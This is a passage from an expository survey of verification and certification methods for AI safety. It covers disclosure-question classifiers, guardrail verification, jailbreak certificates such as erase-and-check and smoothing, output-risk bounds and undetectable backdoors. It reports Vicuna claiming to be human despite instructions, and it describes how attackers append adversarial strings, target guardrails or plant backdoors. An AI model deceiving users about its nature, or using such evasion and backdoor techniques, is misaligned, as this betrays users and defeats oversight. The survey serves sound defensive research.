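The new variants in the table are also easier than they sound, because for the R-U-A-Robot questions they contain typing errors and small word edits but no real rephrasing. When Casadio and colleagues added Vicuna's rephrasings, the boxes grew and the share proved fell to 15.92%. Discarding rephrasings whose embeddings lay too far from the original raised it to 21.89%. The proved boxes then contained 21.65% of 44,013 variants, but that is exactly the number of variants generated to build the boxes. The figure therefore probably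 measures how many of the known variants the proofs reached, and is little evidence about unseen ones.

Results are much better for medical queries, which a chatbot maker might want to detect so that the system never gives medical advice. With robust training, the verifier Marabou proved up to 83.48% of the boxes, and on one set where Marabou proved 82.24%, α,β-CROWN proved 88.41%.

A different shape might help further. *Language Models That Walk the Talk* (2025), a framework for fairness certificates, uses zonotopes, which consist of a centre c and a list of directions g₁ to g_q:

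{ c + β₁g₁ + … + β_q g_q : every β between −1 and 1 }

A zonotope with centre (0, 0) and the single direction (1, 1) is a diagonal line from (−1, −1) to (1, 1), while the smallest box around that line is a square. A zonotope can therefore represent two numbers rising and falling together. On the medical queries, Casadio and colleagues found that the verifier CORA proved 55.73% of the regions when they were represented as zonotopes and 29.10% when they were represented as boxes. The stronger verifiers in their comparison did not support zonotopes as input regions.

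All these rates should be read alongside the number of false alarms, because the property covers only the positive class. A classifier that answers "positive" to every message satisfies it on every box, but a chatbot built on that classifier would disclose that it is a machine even when asked about the weather. Robust training moved the network somewhat towards answering "positive" to everything. With Vicuna's rephrasings included, it recognised 98.63% of the positive test messages, up from 91.29%, but the share of its "positive" answers that were correct fell from 95.68% to 84.97%. That trade-off may be acceptable for a legal duty to disclose.

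### Sentences outside the box, and points that are not sentences

A proof about a box covers a new sentence only if the embedding model places that sentence inside the box. The embedding model is not part of the proof, and nobody has shown that it places every rewording of a question near the original. An attacker can therefore make the chatbot miss the question by finding a wording that falls outside the proved boxes and that the classifier gets wrong.

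The boxes also contain points that don't correspond to any sentence. Seven sentences may be enough to define a box in 30 dimensions, which has 2^30 corners, about a billion. The box contains infinitely many points, but there are only finitely many sentences of any given length, so almost every point in it matches no sentence. No user could trigger a counterexample at a point that matches no sentence, so some of the failed proofs in the table may be false alarms. Casadio and colleagues call this mismatch the embedding gap. Running the embedding model backwards can't close it, because many of the points don't come from any sentence.

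Some boxes contain sentences that don't deserve the box's label. Vicuna rephrased "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" as "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which no longer asks about identity. Two people checked a sample of Vicuna's rephrasings of the R-U-A-Robot messages and judged that 20% and 24% of them no longer deserved the original label. If a box includes such a sentence, the verifier can correctly prove that the network answers "positive" throughout the box, even though that answer is wrong for the sentence. Casadio and colleagues searched for negative messages inside the boxes and found them in at most 3 of 3,400. This is reassuring, although the search could find only negatives that were in the dataset or generated from it.

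For sentences that do land inside a box, the system can get the guarantee more simply. It can compute the embedding, check whether all 30 numbers lie within the limits of a single box, and if so treat the message as a question about identity. This table lookup works for all 3,400 boxes, whether or not a verifier succeeded on them, and requires no proof about a neural network. Casadio and colleagues mention a filter built only from verified boxes but prefer to combine the boxes with the classifier, which may also catch questions that fall outside them. Those extra questions are the reason to have a classifier, but the proofs don't cover them.

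Once the system recognises the question, it must also answer truthfully. Casadio and colleagues propose placing the classifier in front of the language model, so that it sends recognised questions to a simple rule-based program that can give a fixed reply. Engineers can check that program by ordinary means. If the language model writes the reply instead, a proof about the classifier does not cover it. Casadio and colleagues instructed Vicuna to answer every question about its nature with "I am a large language model", but its replies still included a claim to be human, without any disclaimer, at least five times. In January 2021 Gros and colleagues put 100 phrasings of the question to Amazon Alexa and Google Assistant. Alexa confirmed that it was not human in 15 cases and Google Assistant in 35. In most of the other cases, the assistants failed to give a relevant answer rather than giving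 a false one.

Today's models are far more capable, but their replies would lie outside the proof in the same way.

### Guardrail classifiers

The guardrail classifiers that screen prompts and answers can be language models with billions of parameters, far too large for the verifiers that handle safeNLP. *Beyond Red-Teaming* therefore verifies only the last layer. The rest of the network, a transformer, condenses the whole prompt into one list of numbers x. The last layer then computes a weighted sum z = w·x + b and converts it to a score σ(z) between 0 and 1. The classifier flags the prompt if the score exceeds a threshold τ.

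For a box of values of x, there is an exact way to find the lowest score. The function σ always rises with z, so the lowest score occurs where z is lowest. Each term of the sum can be minimised on its own, by taking the lower limit l where the weight is positive and the upper limit u where it is negative:

lowest z = Σ min(wᵢlᵢ, wᵢuᵢ) + b

In one example, the weights are (2, −1) and b = 0.5, the first number is between 0.4 and 0.8, and the second is between 0.1 and 0.6. The lowest z is 2 × 0.4 − 0.6 + 0.5 = 0.7, and σ(0.7) is about 0.67. If the threshold is 0.5, this calculation proves that every point in the box is flagged. If the threshold is 0.8, it gives a counterexample, the point (0.4, 0.6). The method needs no case splitting or search, so it is fast even for a model with 8 billion parameters.

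Kezins and co-workers applied this test to three classifiers they had trained from BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. To define harm, they ran 10,000 toxic examples through each model and drew boxes around the resulting points. In one set-up a single box enclosed all the points, and in another each cluster found by an algorithm had its own box. Every configuration contained a counterexample for all three models.

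Each of the single boxes was certain to contain a counterexample, whatever its geometry, because it enclosed all 10,000 examples and each classifier scored some of them far below its threshold. The Llama model, whose threshold was 0.80, gave scores as low as 0.003. Running the classifiers on the examples would have been enough to find a counterexample. Yet the same Llama classifier had caught all 100 harmful examples in a small test.

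Even if there had been a proof, it would have covered less than the word "harm" suggests. The single box for Llama contained only 23% of the harmful examples that had not been used to draw it. The box for GPT-2 contained 83%, but also many harmless examples, so a classifier that flagged everything inside it would have blocked legitimate messages. All the examples concern toxicity, so no region covers requests about weapons or self-harm.

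Kezins and co-workers could not turn the counterexamples into prompts. A point just before the last layer is a compressed summary of an entire text, and there is no general way to reconstruct the text from it. As with the sentence embeddings, there may be no text to reconstruct, because the transformer maps each possible prompt to one point and the box contains infinitely many points that no prompt maps to. The misclassified examples show that some failures are real, but they do not show that any particular counterexample could arise from a prompt. A proof about the last layer also does not guarantee that the rest of the transformer will map a reworded harmful prompt to a point inside the box.

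The same study also offers a probabilistic measure. It fits one or more normal (bell-shaped) distributions to the points from harmful examples and calculates how much of the fitted distribution scores above the threshold. The calculation is exact because a weighted sum of normally distributed numbers is also normally distributed.

| Model behind the classifier | Share of fitted distribution flagged | Harmful test examples flagged | Share of fitted distribution flagged at a more cautious threshold |
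|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 90% | 85% | 98% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80% | 100% | 80% (same threshold) |
| BERT | 55% | 86% | 100% |

The fitted shares are a doubtful guide to safety. GPT-2 has the highest share, although it was the least accurate of the three classifiers on the test examples. BERT's share is 55%, far below the 86% of harmful examples it caught, which suggests that the fitted distribution matches the data poorly. BERT's share reaches 100% at the more cautious threshold, but at that threshold it also flagged 59 of the 100 harmless test examples. Even with a perfect fit, the shares would describe an average harmful prompt, not the worst one.

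### Proofs that pass through the transformer

Both of these approaches leave the transformer outside the proof. It is hard to include mainly because of attention, the operation that relates the words of a text to one another. For each pair of tokens (words or pieces of words), attention multiplies numbers computed from one token by numbers computed from the other and adds the products to get a score. Softmax then turns the scores into weights that sum to 1. A verifier that has only a range for each of two numbers must bound their product, which is not linear in the two together.

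If x and y both lie between 0 and 1, then xy ≤ x and xy ≤ y. Each bound is linear and correct, but each is sometimes poor. At x = 1 and y = 0 the product is 0, the bound x gives 1 and the bound y gives 0. Taking the smaller of the two is better everywhere, but the result is no longer linear, and carrying both options through every layer multiplies the number of cases. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, rewrite the choice with a ReLU:

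min(x, y) = x − ReLU(x − y)

Verifiers already have good linear bounds for ReLUs, including ones with adjustable slopes, so the same methods now work inside attention. Liu and colleagues tested this on ten transformers that classify text as positive or negative, with 140 verification tasks for each. On most tasks, the approach gave more precise results than the previous leading method but took somewhat longer. The models are small and do not generate text.

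Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, went further and applied their method to GPT-2 small, a 2019 text generator with 124 million parameters. They use a more flexible relative of the zonotope that can represent products exactly, as polynomials. They report certificates for individual attention heads, the units that determine which earlier words a token draws on, and for the model from end to end. They believe the end-to-end certificates are the first for a model of this size.

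The regions are very small. Zhang and colleagues let every number in every token's embedding vary within a fixed radius, and they calculate that a radius of 0.001 to 0.002 is 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest different token. Replacing even one token would therefore require a move 14 to 33 times as large as the certificate allows, so the original prompt is the only one in the region that an attacker could type.

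Even there, certification soon fails as the radius grows. Zhang and colleagues used 60 test sentences to examine two heads in GPT-2's first layer that earlier research had linked to repeated words. At a radius of 0.0005, they could certify that the token receiving most attention stays the same in every sentence for one head, but in only 1.7% of sentences for the other. At 0.002, they could certify neither head. For a larger version of GPT-2, with 355 million parameters, the method certified 41.1% of cases, while a search for counterexamples found none in 90.9%. Each sample took about 45 minutes.

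The certificates for deeper layers and for the whole model also depend on an unproven step. The method replaces the earlier layers with a linear approximation around the original input and adds an allowance for the error. A proof needs an allowance at least as large as the worst error anywhere in the region. Zhang and colleagues have a formula that guarantees this, but it is loose, so they estimate the error from sampled points and multiply the estimate by a safety factor, 1.5 for a very small BERT model and 2 for GPT-2. They chose the factors by comparing the certificates with borderline cases from an attack search. In 450 combinations of input and radius, 150 of them on GPT-2, they found no counterexample to a certificate.

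They describe all their certified results as sound. The first-layer results are sound by the usual definition, because they don't use the sampled estimate. The other results do use it, and sampling can miss the point where the error is largest. Doubling the estimate makes a false certificate less likely but doesn't rule it out.

*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, September 2026) verifies, one layer at a time, the stand-in networks that researchers use to interpret language models. A stand-in copies what a layer does, but each of its neurons responds to a recognisable topic, so a safety auditor might block a request because a neuron for "cultivating a pathogen" is active. This is useful only if the stand-in still matches the real layer when someone rewords the request. For a set of possible inputs to the layer, a verifier proves that the stand-in's output never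 differs from the real layer's by more than some number δ.

Ladner and Althoff describe rewordings by taking the embeddings of each word and all its synonyms, drawing the smallest convex shape around them, and combining these shapes for the whole sentence. Unlike the region for GPT-2 above, this one contains other sentences. Verifiers cannot yet track this region through a full model, so at each layer Ladner and Althoff instead draw a new shape around the internal values that altered inputs produced there. The bound is proven for that shape, but other rewordings may produce values outside it, so the bounds for the separate layers do not combine into a guarantee about the model.

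In GPT-2 the mismatch grows in the later layers. Direct attacks also find larger differences there, so the growth is not just a weakness of the verifier. Training a stand-in with verification in mind cut the proved bound by about 90% at one layer. Still, of the 20 most active features for a sentence, only two or three provably stayed active under rewording. This may be partly due to GPT-2 itself. Replacing a single word with a synonym changed its predicted next token in 21% of cases, and no verifier can prove that those predictions are stable.

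Even a stable next token would not amount to compliance with a disclosure duty. "Yes, I'm an AI" and "I'm an AI, yes" are both truthful but begin with different tokens, and a reply that begins "I am" can continue truthfully with "an AI" or falsely with "a person". The duty concerns the complete reply, so its specification would have to identify every truthful answer, however it is worded. This is the same problem as recognising the question, but applied to the model's output.

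## Guarantees that hold with a stated probability

Verifiers that work through a network's arithmetic have so far handled models up to about the size of GPT-2. Statistical methods can handle much larger models because they only need to run the model many times and count the results. Their guarantees come with a probability, and it is easy to misunderstand what that probability refers to.

People use the term "probabilistic safety guarantee" for claims that restrict an attacker to very different degrees. One developer might claim, with 99.9% confidence, that no change to an input below a certain size would alter a model's answer. This covers everything an attacker could do within that limit, and the remaining 0.1% is the chance that the developer's own random sampling was misleading. Another developer might claim that at most 2% of a model's possible replies to one particular prompt break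 a rule. A third might claim that at most 2% of replies to users' prompts break the rule, which is an average over the prompts as well as the replies.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing turns any classifier into one that decides by a vote over noisy copies of the input. For images, the noise shifts each pixel value by a random amount drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) calculates how far an attacker can move an input before the vote can change.

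Suppose there are two possible answers, and the network gives the right one on a share p of the noisy copies of a photo. An attacker shifts the photo by a distance d, measured in a straight line through the space of pixel values, and the cloud of noisy copies shifts with it. The proof uses nothing about the network except p, so it has to allow for the worst network that fits. That network makes all its mistakes on the side the attacker is moving towards, beyond a flat boundary at right angles to the move. The boundary must leave a share p of the original cloud on the near side, so it lies σ·Φ⁻¹(p) from the photo, where Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a share p of a bell curve falls. After the move, the share of right answers is

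Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ)

This is above one half, so the right answer still wins the vote, as long as

d < σ·Φ⁻¹(p)

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2.33 and the radius is about 1.16. If p is 0.9, the radius falls to 0.64. Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can certify a larger radius from p alone.

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a distance of 1 is enough to change one pixel from black to white, or 1,000 pixels by 8 steps each on the usual 0-to-255 scale. Shifting all 150,528 values of a full-size photo by 8 steps is a distance of about 12, far outside the guarantee.

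For a large network, nobody can calculate p exactly, so the developer estimates it from a sample and uses a lower confidence limit. If all of 1,000 noisy copies get the same answer, p is at least 0.993 with 99.9% confidence, and the radius for σ = 0.5 is 1.23. If all of 100,000 copies agree, the radius is 1.91, so a hundred times as much computation extends the radius by about half. The confidence level applies to each certificate separately, so a developer who certifies 1,000 photos at 99.9% should allow for about one false certificate. The deployed classifier also has to sample noise for every answer, and an attacker who can resubmit an input gets a new draw each time.

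The method's great advantage is that it works with networks of any size or design. On ImageNet, a standard collection of full-size photos in 1,000 classes, Cohen and colleagues certified correct answers for 49% of test images at a radius of 0.5, 37% at 1.0 and 12% at 3.0. More noise allows a larger radius but hides more of the picture. The classifier they used for radius 3.0 recognised only 44% of unaltered photos, compared with 67% for the one used at 0.5.

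### Certificates for prompts

The early certificates for prompts relied on deleting or replacing pieces of text instead of adding noise to numbers, because a word can't change by a small amount the way a pixel can.

Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, proposed a method called erase-and-check. Attackers at the time often added a string of nonsense to a harmful request to make the model comply. Erase-and-check removes tokens from the end of a prompt one at a time and runs a safety filter on every shortened version. If the filter flags any version, the system blocks the prompt. When an attacker has added at most 20 tokens and the system erases up to 20, one of the versions is the original request. Whatever the attacker added, the system will then block the prompt if the filter flags the original.

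The certified detection rate is therefore the filter's accuracy on harmful prompts with no attack added. This was 92% with Llama 2 as the filter and 100% with a small classifier trained for the task. Shortening a safe prompt can cause a false alarm. For example, "How do I kill a Python process?" contains "How do I kill". The Llama 2 version still passed 97% of safe prompts.

The number of checks depends on where the attacker may put the extra tokens. If the attacker adds 20 tokens at the end, the system has to run 21 checks. If the 20 tokens can be scattered anywhere in a prompt of 100 tokens, it has to run about 7 × 10^20. The certificate does not cover a request that the attacker rewrites from scratch, because erasing tokens cannot recover the original wording.

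SmoothLLM, described in Robey's *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2024), is closer to randomised smoothing. It changes random characters in several copies of a prompt, runs the language model on each and takes a majority vote. Its original certificate assumes that an attack always fails once at least k of its characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) relaxes this by allowing the attack to still work with probability at most ε, which it estimates from data. The relaxed assumption is more realistic for known attacks, but it may not hold for new ones, because an attacker can look for a string that still works after its characters are changed.

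The best-supported recent certificates avoid such assumptions. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, certify a safety detector, a language model with instructions to judge whether a prompt is harmful. In one version, the system hides each token with probability 0.1, and the detector's score is the share of these partly hidden copies that it judges harmful. Suppose an attacker replaces d tokens. With probability 0.1^d, all of the replaced tokens are hidden, and the detector sees exactly what it would have seen without the attack. The proof has to assume that it could be wrong on every other copy, so

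score after the attack ≥ score before − (1 − 0.1^d)

Even if the original score is 1, the guaranteed score is only 0.1 after one replacement and 0.01 after two. A detector that flags prompts at a score of 0.5 would get no guarantee. Chen and colleagues instead flag any prompt with a score above 0.000046, or 46 noisy copies in a million. The formula can then certify up to four replacements, since 0.1^4 is 0.0001, which is still above the threshold.

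On 50 harmful requests, a detector based on GPT-4o was certified to withstand an average of about two replaced tokens anywhere in the prompt. A detector based on Llama-3-8B averaged 6.4 to 6.6 replaced tokens in a setting designed for attacks at the end of a prompt. In that setting, the first ten tokens stay fixed and the system hides or replaces a quarter of the rest. The certificates cover only replacements, not insertions or deletions.

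These results depend heavily on the very low threshold. When Chen and colleagues raised it to 0.1 in six configurations, the average radius fell to zero. They chose the threshold using harmless prompts, but caution that this does not measure how often the detector would raise false alarms in general. Sampling also takes a lot of computation. Each certificate required a million noisy copies, and a deployed detector would need about 22,000 copies of every message to expect one hit at the threshold.

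Another limit would remain even with more computation. Chen and colleagues estimated by hand that one can change an average of 2.12 tokens in these requests before the harmful meaning may disappear. A detector with a much larger radius would have to flag prompts that had become harmless. Yet an attacker can replace every word of a request and keep its meaning, so counting changed tokens is a poor way to describe what attackers do.

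*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger average certified radius, 14.6 tokens, but its proof does not support even a radius of one. The experiments used 100,000 samples per prompt and about 450 hours of graphics-processor time in total. For each sample, the system shows the model a random 70% of the prompt's tokens, and it then takes a majority vote. If an attacker changes one token, that token is visible in 70% of the samples, and the proof has to assume that all of those votes could change. The proof therefore requires the winning side's lead to exceed 2(1 − ρ), where ρ is the chance that every altered token is hidden. For one altered token ρ is 0.3, so the lead would have to exceed 140% of the votes, which is impossible. The theorem states a weaker condition, 1 − 2ρ, which does not follow from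 the proof. The defence cut the success rate of a standard attack from 84.2% to 1.2% in tests, so it may still be useful without a proven guarantee.

*Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) extends prompt certificates to safety detectors that process both text and images. Its certificate covers attacks that change both at once, as long as the number of altered tokens and the size of the change to the image each stay within a set limit.

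### Every likely reply to one prompt

The certificates for safety detectors cover the prompt but not the model's reply. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and multiplying the probabilities of a reply's tokens gives the probability of the whole reply. In principle, one could list every possible reply to a prompt, judge each one and add up the probabilities of those that comply. There are far too many replies to do this, but a few of them often account for much of the probability.

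Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, use this to calculate bounds. Their program builds a tree in which each branch is a partial or complete reply. At every step it takes the most probable unresolved branch. If the reply is complete, an automatic judge decides whether it obeys the rule. If the reply is incomplete, the program runs the model once to get the probability of every possible next token, and adds the new branches to the tree.

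Suppose the program has so far found compliant replies with a total probability of 0.65 and violations with a total probability of 0.15, leaving 0.20 unresolved. The probability of a compliant reply is then between 0.65 (if every unresolved branch leads to a violation) and 0.85 (if none does). These bounds need no confidence level because they don't rely on sampling. They are valid whenever the program stops, and running it longer can only tighten them.

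Wadhwa and colleagues tested five models with 4 billion to 70 billion parameters on three rules: do not reveal an email address from a leaked collection, do not write code that matches known insecure patterns, and do not write toxic text. Each rule had 300 prompts, most of which combined a request with instructions designed to provoke a violation. The table shows the results for toxicity. A prompt counts as risky if the model obeys the rule less than 90% of the time, and as safe otherwise.

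| Model | Chance of a non-toxic reply, average bounds | Average bounds from sampling replies | Prompts proved risky / proved safe / undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 68.4% to 90.8% | 65.4% to 99.7% | 54 / 142 / 104 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 56.6% to 78.6% | 55.2% to 99.6% | 93 / 74 / 133 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.4% to 39.4% | 0.2% to 97.7% | 262 / 0 / 38 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 3.1% to 31.7% | 2.0% to 95.4% | 281 / 1 / 18 |
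| Llama-3.3-70B | 2.2% to 23.7% | 1.1% to 97.2% | 279 / 1 / 20 |

BEAVER's bounds are 21 to 39 percentage points apart, which is wide but often narrow enough to tell whether a prompt is risky. The comparison method samples replies at random and adds up the probabilities of the distinct ones. Its upper bounds are nearly useless because each individual toxic reply has a tiny probability. BEAVER does better partly because a reply violates the toxicity rule as soon as its opening is toxic, so the program can count every reply that begins that way as a violation without exploring the rest.

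Each prompt takes about two minutes to run. With 32 prompts running at once, all 300 for a rule take less than 25 minutes on one H100 graphics processor, or on two H100s for the 70-billion-parameter model.

The replies in these tests had at most 32 tokens, about two lines of text, and the email test allowed only 16. Length is a serious obstacle. If a model gives its most likely token a probability of 90% at every step, the most likely reply has a probability of 3.4% after 32 tokens and less than 0.1% after 66. The program stopped exploring branches that fell below 0.1%, so for an answer of several paragraphs, almost all the probability would remain unresolved unless the judge could identify violations from the first few words.

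A prompt labeled "safe" can still produce a violation in up to one reply in ten. If the rate is exactly one in ten, a user who asks the same question seven times has a better than even chance of getting at least one violation. A developer can set a stricter threshold, but unresolved branches then make it harder to prove any prompt safe.

Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, also search the tree of replies, but look for violations instead of following the most probable branches. They compare the model's internal values on 64 harmful and 64 harmless replies to find a direction associated with harm, then favour branches that are likely and point in that direction. Their program adds up only the true probabilities of the harmful replies it finds. This total can't exceed the real chance of harm, so it is a sound lower bound even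 if the direction is misleading.

The upper bound comes from ordinary sampling and holds with 95% confidence. For one request for dangerous chemical information, the chance that Llama 3.2 3B would give a forbidden answer was at least 0.00004% and at most 5.2%, with sampling restricted to the ten most likely tokens at each step. For a similar request to Microsoft's Phi-4 under the same settings, the lower bound was about 2 × 10^−14 and the upper bound was 26.4%. The upper bounds are so high because each method was limited to 1,000 tokens, which is enough for about a dozen replies from Phi-4. Each experiment covered several settings and took about an hour on one H100 GPU.

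A lower bound on harm can prove that a model sometimes breaks a rule, even when thousands of samples would contain no violation, but it cannot prove that the model is safe. Wadhwa and colleagues built their own version of the lower-bound method and found that, with the same budget, it proved fewer prompts risky than BEAVER did and, as expected, proved none safe.

Both methods need the model's probabilities for the next token. Outsiders can therefore apply them to models with public weights, while a company that keeps its weights private would have to run them itself. Each result also applies only to one exact prompt. If the user adds a word, the probabilities change and someone has to run the program again.

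### Average risk over many prompts

A developer who cannot check every prompt can use conformal risk control, a family of methods that bound a system's average risk by testing it on a sample. The developer runs the system on a calibration set, a collection of prompts set aside for this purpose, and gives each reply a risk score between 0 and 1. The average score plus a margin for sampling error is an upper bound on the average risk for future prompts.

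Kang, Chen and Li (2026), in *C-SafeGen*, apply this to language models. Their system checks a reply as the model writes it, roughly one claim at a time. When a guardrail classifier objects to a claim, the system goes back and has the model write it again. One of their two formulas for the risk limit uses the function

h(a, b) = a·ln(a/b) + (1 − a)·ln((1 − a)/(1 − b))

which measures how surprising an observed average a would be if the true average were b. With N calibration prompts and an allowed error of δ, the limit is the value of b above a at which N·h(a, b) = ln(1/δ). Suppose 20 of 1,000 replies break the rule, so a = 0.02. For 95% confidence, the limit is about 3.3%. The system uses whichever of the two formulas gives the lower limit.

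The theorem in the paper is worded as if it limited the risk of each reply, but the proof limits only the average risk across replies. If 2% of replies are certain violations and the rest are harmless, the average risk is 2%, yet no limit below 100% holds for 99% of individual replies.

The calculation also assumes that the calibration and future prompts are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would not change their statistical pattern. This holds if both sets are drawn at random from the same population, but not if someone chooses the future prompts for their effect on the system.

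In the example, suppose attackers find a prompt that always works and their messages make up 5% of the traffic. The other 95% still has an average risk of 2%, so the new average is

0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 100% = 6.9%

This is more than twice the certified limit of 3.3%. The limit fails once such attackers send more than about 1.3% of the messages. The attackers' own success rate is 100%, not 2% or 3.3%. The developer could add an allowance for the attackers' share of traffic, but would have to know that share in advance. Even a correct average is of little use where a single success is enough to do the harm, as when an agent sends a customer's records to a stranger.

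Adding attacks to the calibration set helps only against similar attacks. Kang and colleagues tested their system on harmful requests containing strings that an automated search had optimised to defeat the underlying language model. The average risk stayed below the certified 10% limit in every setting they tried. But the search did not target the guardrail or the rewriting step, which an adaptive attacker would. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that new kinds of attack could push the risk above the limit.

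Distributional results are more useful when they show that a system is unsafe. Wadhwa and colleagues drew 300 prompts at random from a large set of combinations of requests and adversarial instructions, and ran BEAVER on each. With 95% confidence, at least 42% of the combinations in the email test gave each of the five models a more than 10% chance of revealing a listed address. An attacker who picks combinations at random can do at least this well, and one who chooses carefully can probably do much better. A lower limit on risk therefore still holds when the attacker chooses the combinations, but an upper limit may not.

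### Attackers and judges

Only the certificates for altered inputs hold fully against an attacker who adapts to the defence, because they cover every change within their limits, including changes designed with complete knowledge of the system. For text, those limits are a few replaced tokens, or a short addition to a request that a filter already recognises. BEAVER's bounds remain true for the prompt it examined, but the attacker can send a different one. A limit on average risk no longer holds against such an attacker.

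All of these guarantees also depend on the filter or judge that decides whether a prompt or reply is a violation. Erase-and-check certifies 92% of harmful prompts because its filter misses the other 8% even without an attack. In one experiment by Nazeri and colleagues, the judge counted a reply as harmful if it named any of three software tools. It flagged a reply that warned that hacking is illegal and then named a common network-analysis package. It would have missed a reply that gave real help without naming any of the tools.

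C-SafeGen uses the same guardrail model to steer the writing and to score its risk. If the model misses some kind of harmful reply, the system will neither rewrite such replies nor count them, and the certified risk will look low. An attacker who knows this can ask for a harmful answer in a form that the guardrail does not detect.

For a legal duty, the judge would have to apply the law. BEAVER accepts any deterministic program as the judge, but the program's only input is the reply. It must therefore give "Yes, I'm a person" the same verdict whether the reply is a false answer to a user who sincerely wants to know or a harmless line in a play the user asked the chatbot to perform.

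## What hardness and impossibility theorems rule out

The methods described so far often fail for practical reasons, such as too little computing time or a poor description of the rule, and better tools may fix some of these problems. Other researchers have tried to prove that some guarantees are impossible however good the tools become. Each of their theorems depends on premises about the system, the attacker or the checker, and a developer can often make one of those premises false.

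### Rice's theorem and arbitrary programs

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice proved that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether that program's behaviour has a given property, provided that some programs have the property and others lack it. The property must concern what the program does with its inputs, not how its code is written. "Never gives a forbidden answer" is such a property. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) uses computability theory, the same area of mathematics, to argue that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary AI system would harm people.

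*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) explains why no verifier can correctly judge whether every program is safe. If such a verifier existed, an adversary could write a program that runs it on the program's own code, then gives a forbidden answer if the verdict is "safe" and behaves well if the verdict is "unsafe". The verifier would be wrong about that program in either case.

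The undecidability argument needs programs with no fixed limit on memory or running time, so it does not apply to a fixed neural network, which performs a set number of operations on an input of limited size and always finishes. Melo and colleagues point out that someone could in principle try all 2^L inputs of L bits and check each output. The property is therefore decidable, though not by any computer that could be built. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^4,699 different prompts of 1,000 tokens. The obstacle is the amount of computation required, as it is for verifying ReLU networks, which is NP-complete.

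Verification can be even harder for transformers. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024), in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, studied whether any input makes a transformer produce a given output. This question is undecidable for the idealised transformers that theorists usually study. It becomes decidable when the arithmetic has a fixed number of digits, as on a real computer, but some versions are still NEXPTIME-hard, which rules out a polynomial-time method even if P = NP. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (2025) proves that checking whether two transformers of a simplified kind accept exactly the same texts can take exponential memory. The hard cases in that proof are transformers that encode very large counters, so a class of transformers that cannot do this may be easier to verify.

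An agent runs a model in a loop, and Melo and colleagues warn that the loop may never end even though each call to the model ends. If the agent can also store unlimited notes and read them back, Rice's theorem can apply. Limiting the number of steps and the amount of storage makes the system finite again.

More importantly, nobody has to certify arbitrary programs. Rice's theorem allows a verifier to prove some programs safe and answer "unknown" for the rest, and developers can design a system that the verifier can prove safe. Melo and colleagues describe a simple design in which a judge program checks each output and replaces any it rejects with an approved default. The combined system's output always passes the judge's check, whatever the model does, as long as both the model and the judge always finish. The remaining difficulty is writing the judge, because it is much harder to check that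 an answer is lawful than that it is a number between 0 and 1.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, objects that safety properties are decidable only for one finite machine at a time. A system that rewrites its own code may become any of infinitely many machines, and no algorithm can decide for every such system whether its next rewrite will preserve a safety property. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that a safety certificate can last only if the system has stopped changing its behaviour.

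This goes further than the theorem supports, because it again concerns arbitrary systems and arbitrary changes. If every output must pass through a fixed filter that the system cannot rewrite, the filter's guarantee still holds however the rest of the system changes. A developer can also freeze the model and verify each new version before using it. Gumbau Mezquita regards shields and similar measures as sacrificing generality, speed or exactness. That is fair, but a developer who needs a guarantee can choose to accept those losses.

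### Backdoors that an audit cannot find

An auditor who receives a finished model may have to treat the trainer as the attacker. A backdoor is a hidden mechanism that lets anyone with a secret key change the model's answer by slightly altering the input. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that hires an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company could then sell applicants tiny changes to their forms, such as a different last digit in the loan amount, that guarantee approval.

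The first theorem in "Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" covers every classifier and an auditor who can only submit inputs and see outputs. It assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Much of modern cryptography needs the same assumption. Under this assumption, a trainer can add a backdoor such that no efficient auditor will find even one input on which the altered model differs from the original. An auditor who could also read the weights might detect the backdoor, but still couldn't trigger it.

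The second theorem shows that even an auditor who sees everything, including the weights and the training data, cannot tell a backdoored model from a clean one. It applies to far fewer models, only two kinds of network with a single hidden layer and randomly drawn features. For one kind, the proof assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard, an assumption shared by much of the cryptography designed to resist quantum computers. For the other kind, which uses ReLUs, it assumes that a faint pattern confined to a few of many variables is hard to detect. To plant the backdoor, the trainer tampers only with the random numbers and otherwise follows the agreed algorithm on the agreed data.

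Goldwasser and colleagues call this a significant obstacle to certifying robustness. Suppose an honest trainer produces a network with no adversarial examples, and a dishonest one produces a network that no fast test can distinguish from the first but that has an adversarial example near every input. A sound verifier must refuse to certify the second network. If the verifier is also fast, it must almost always refuse the first one too, because otherwise it could be used to distinguish the two.

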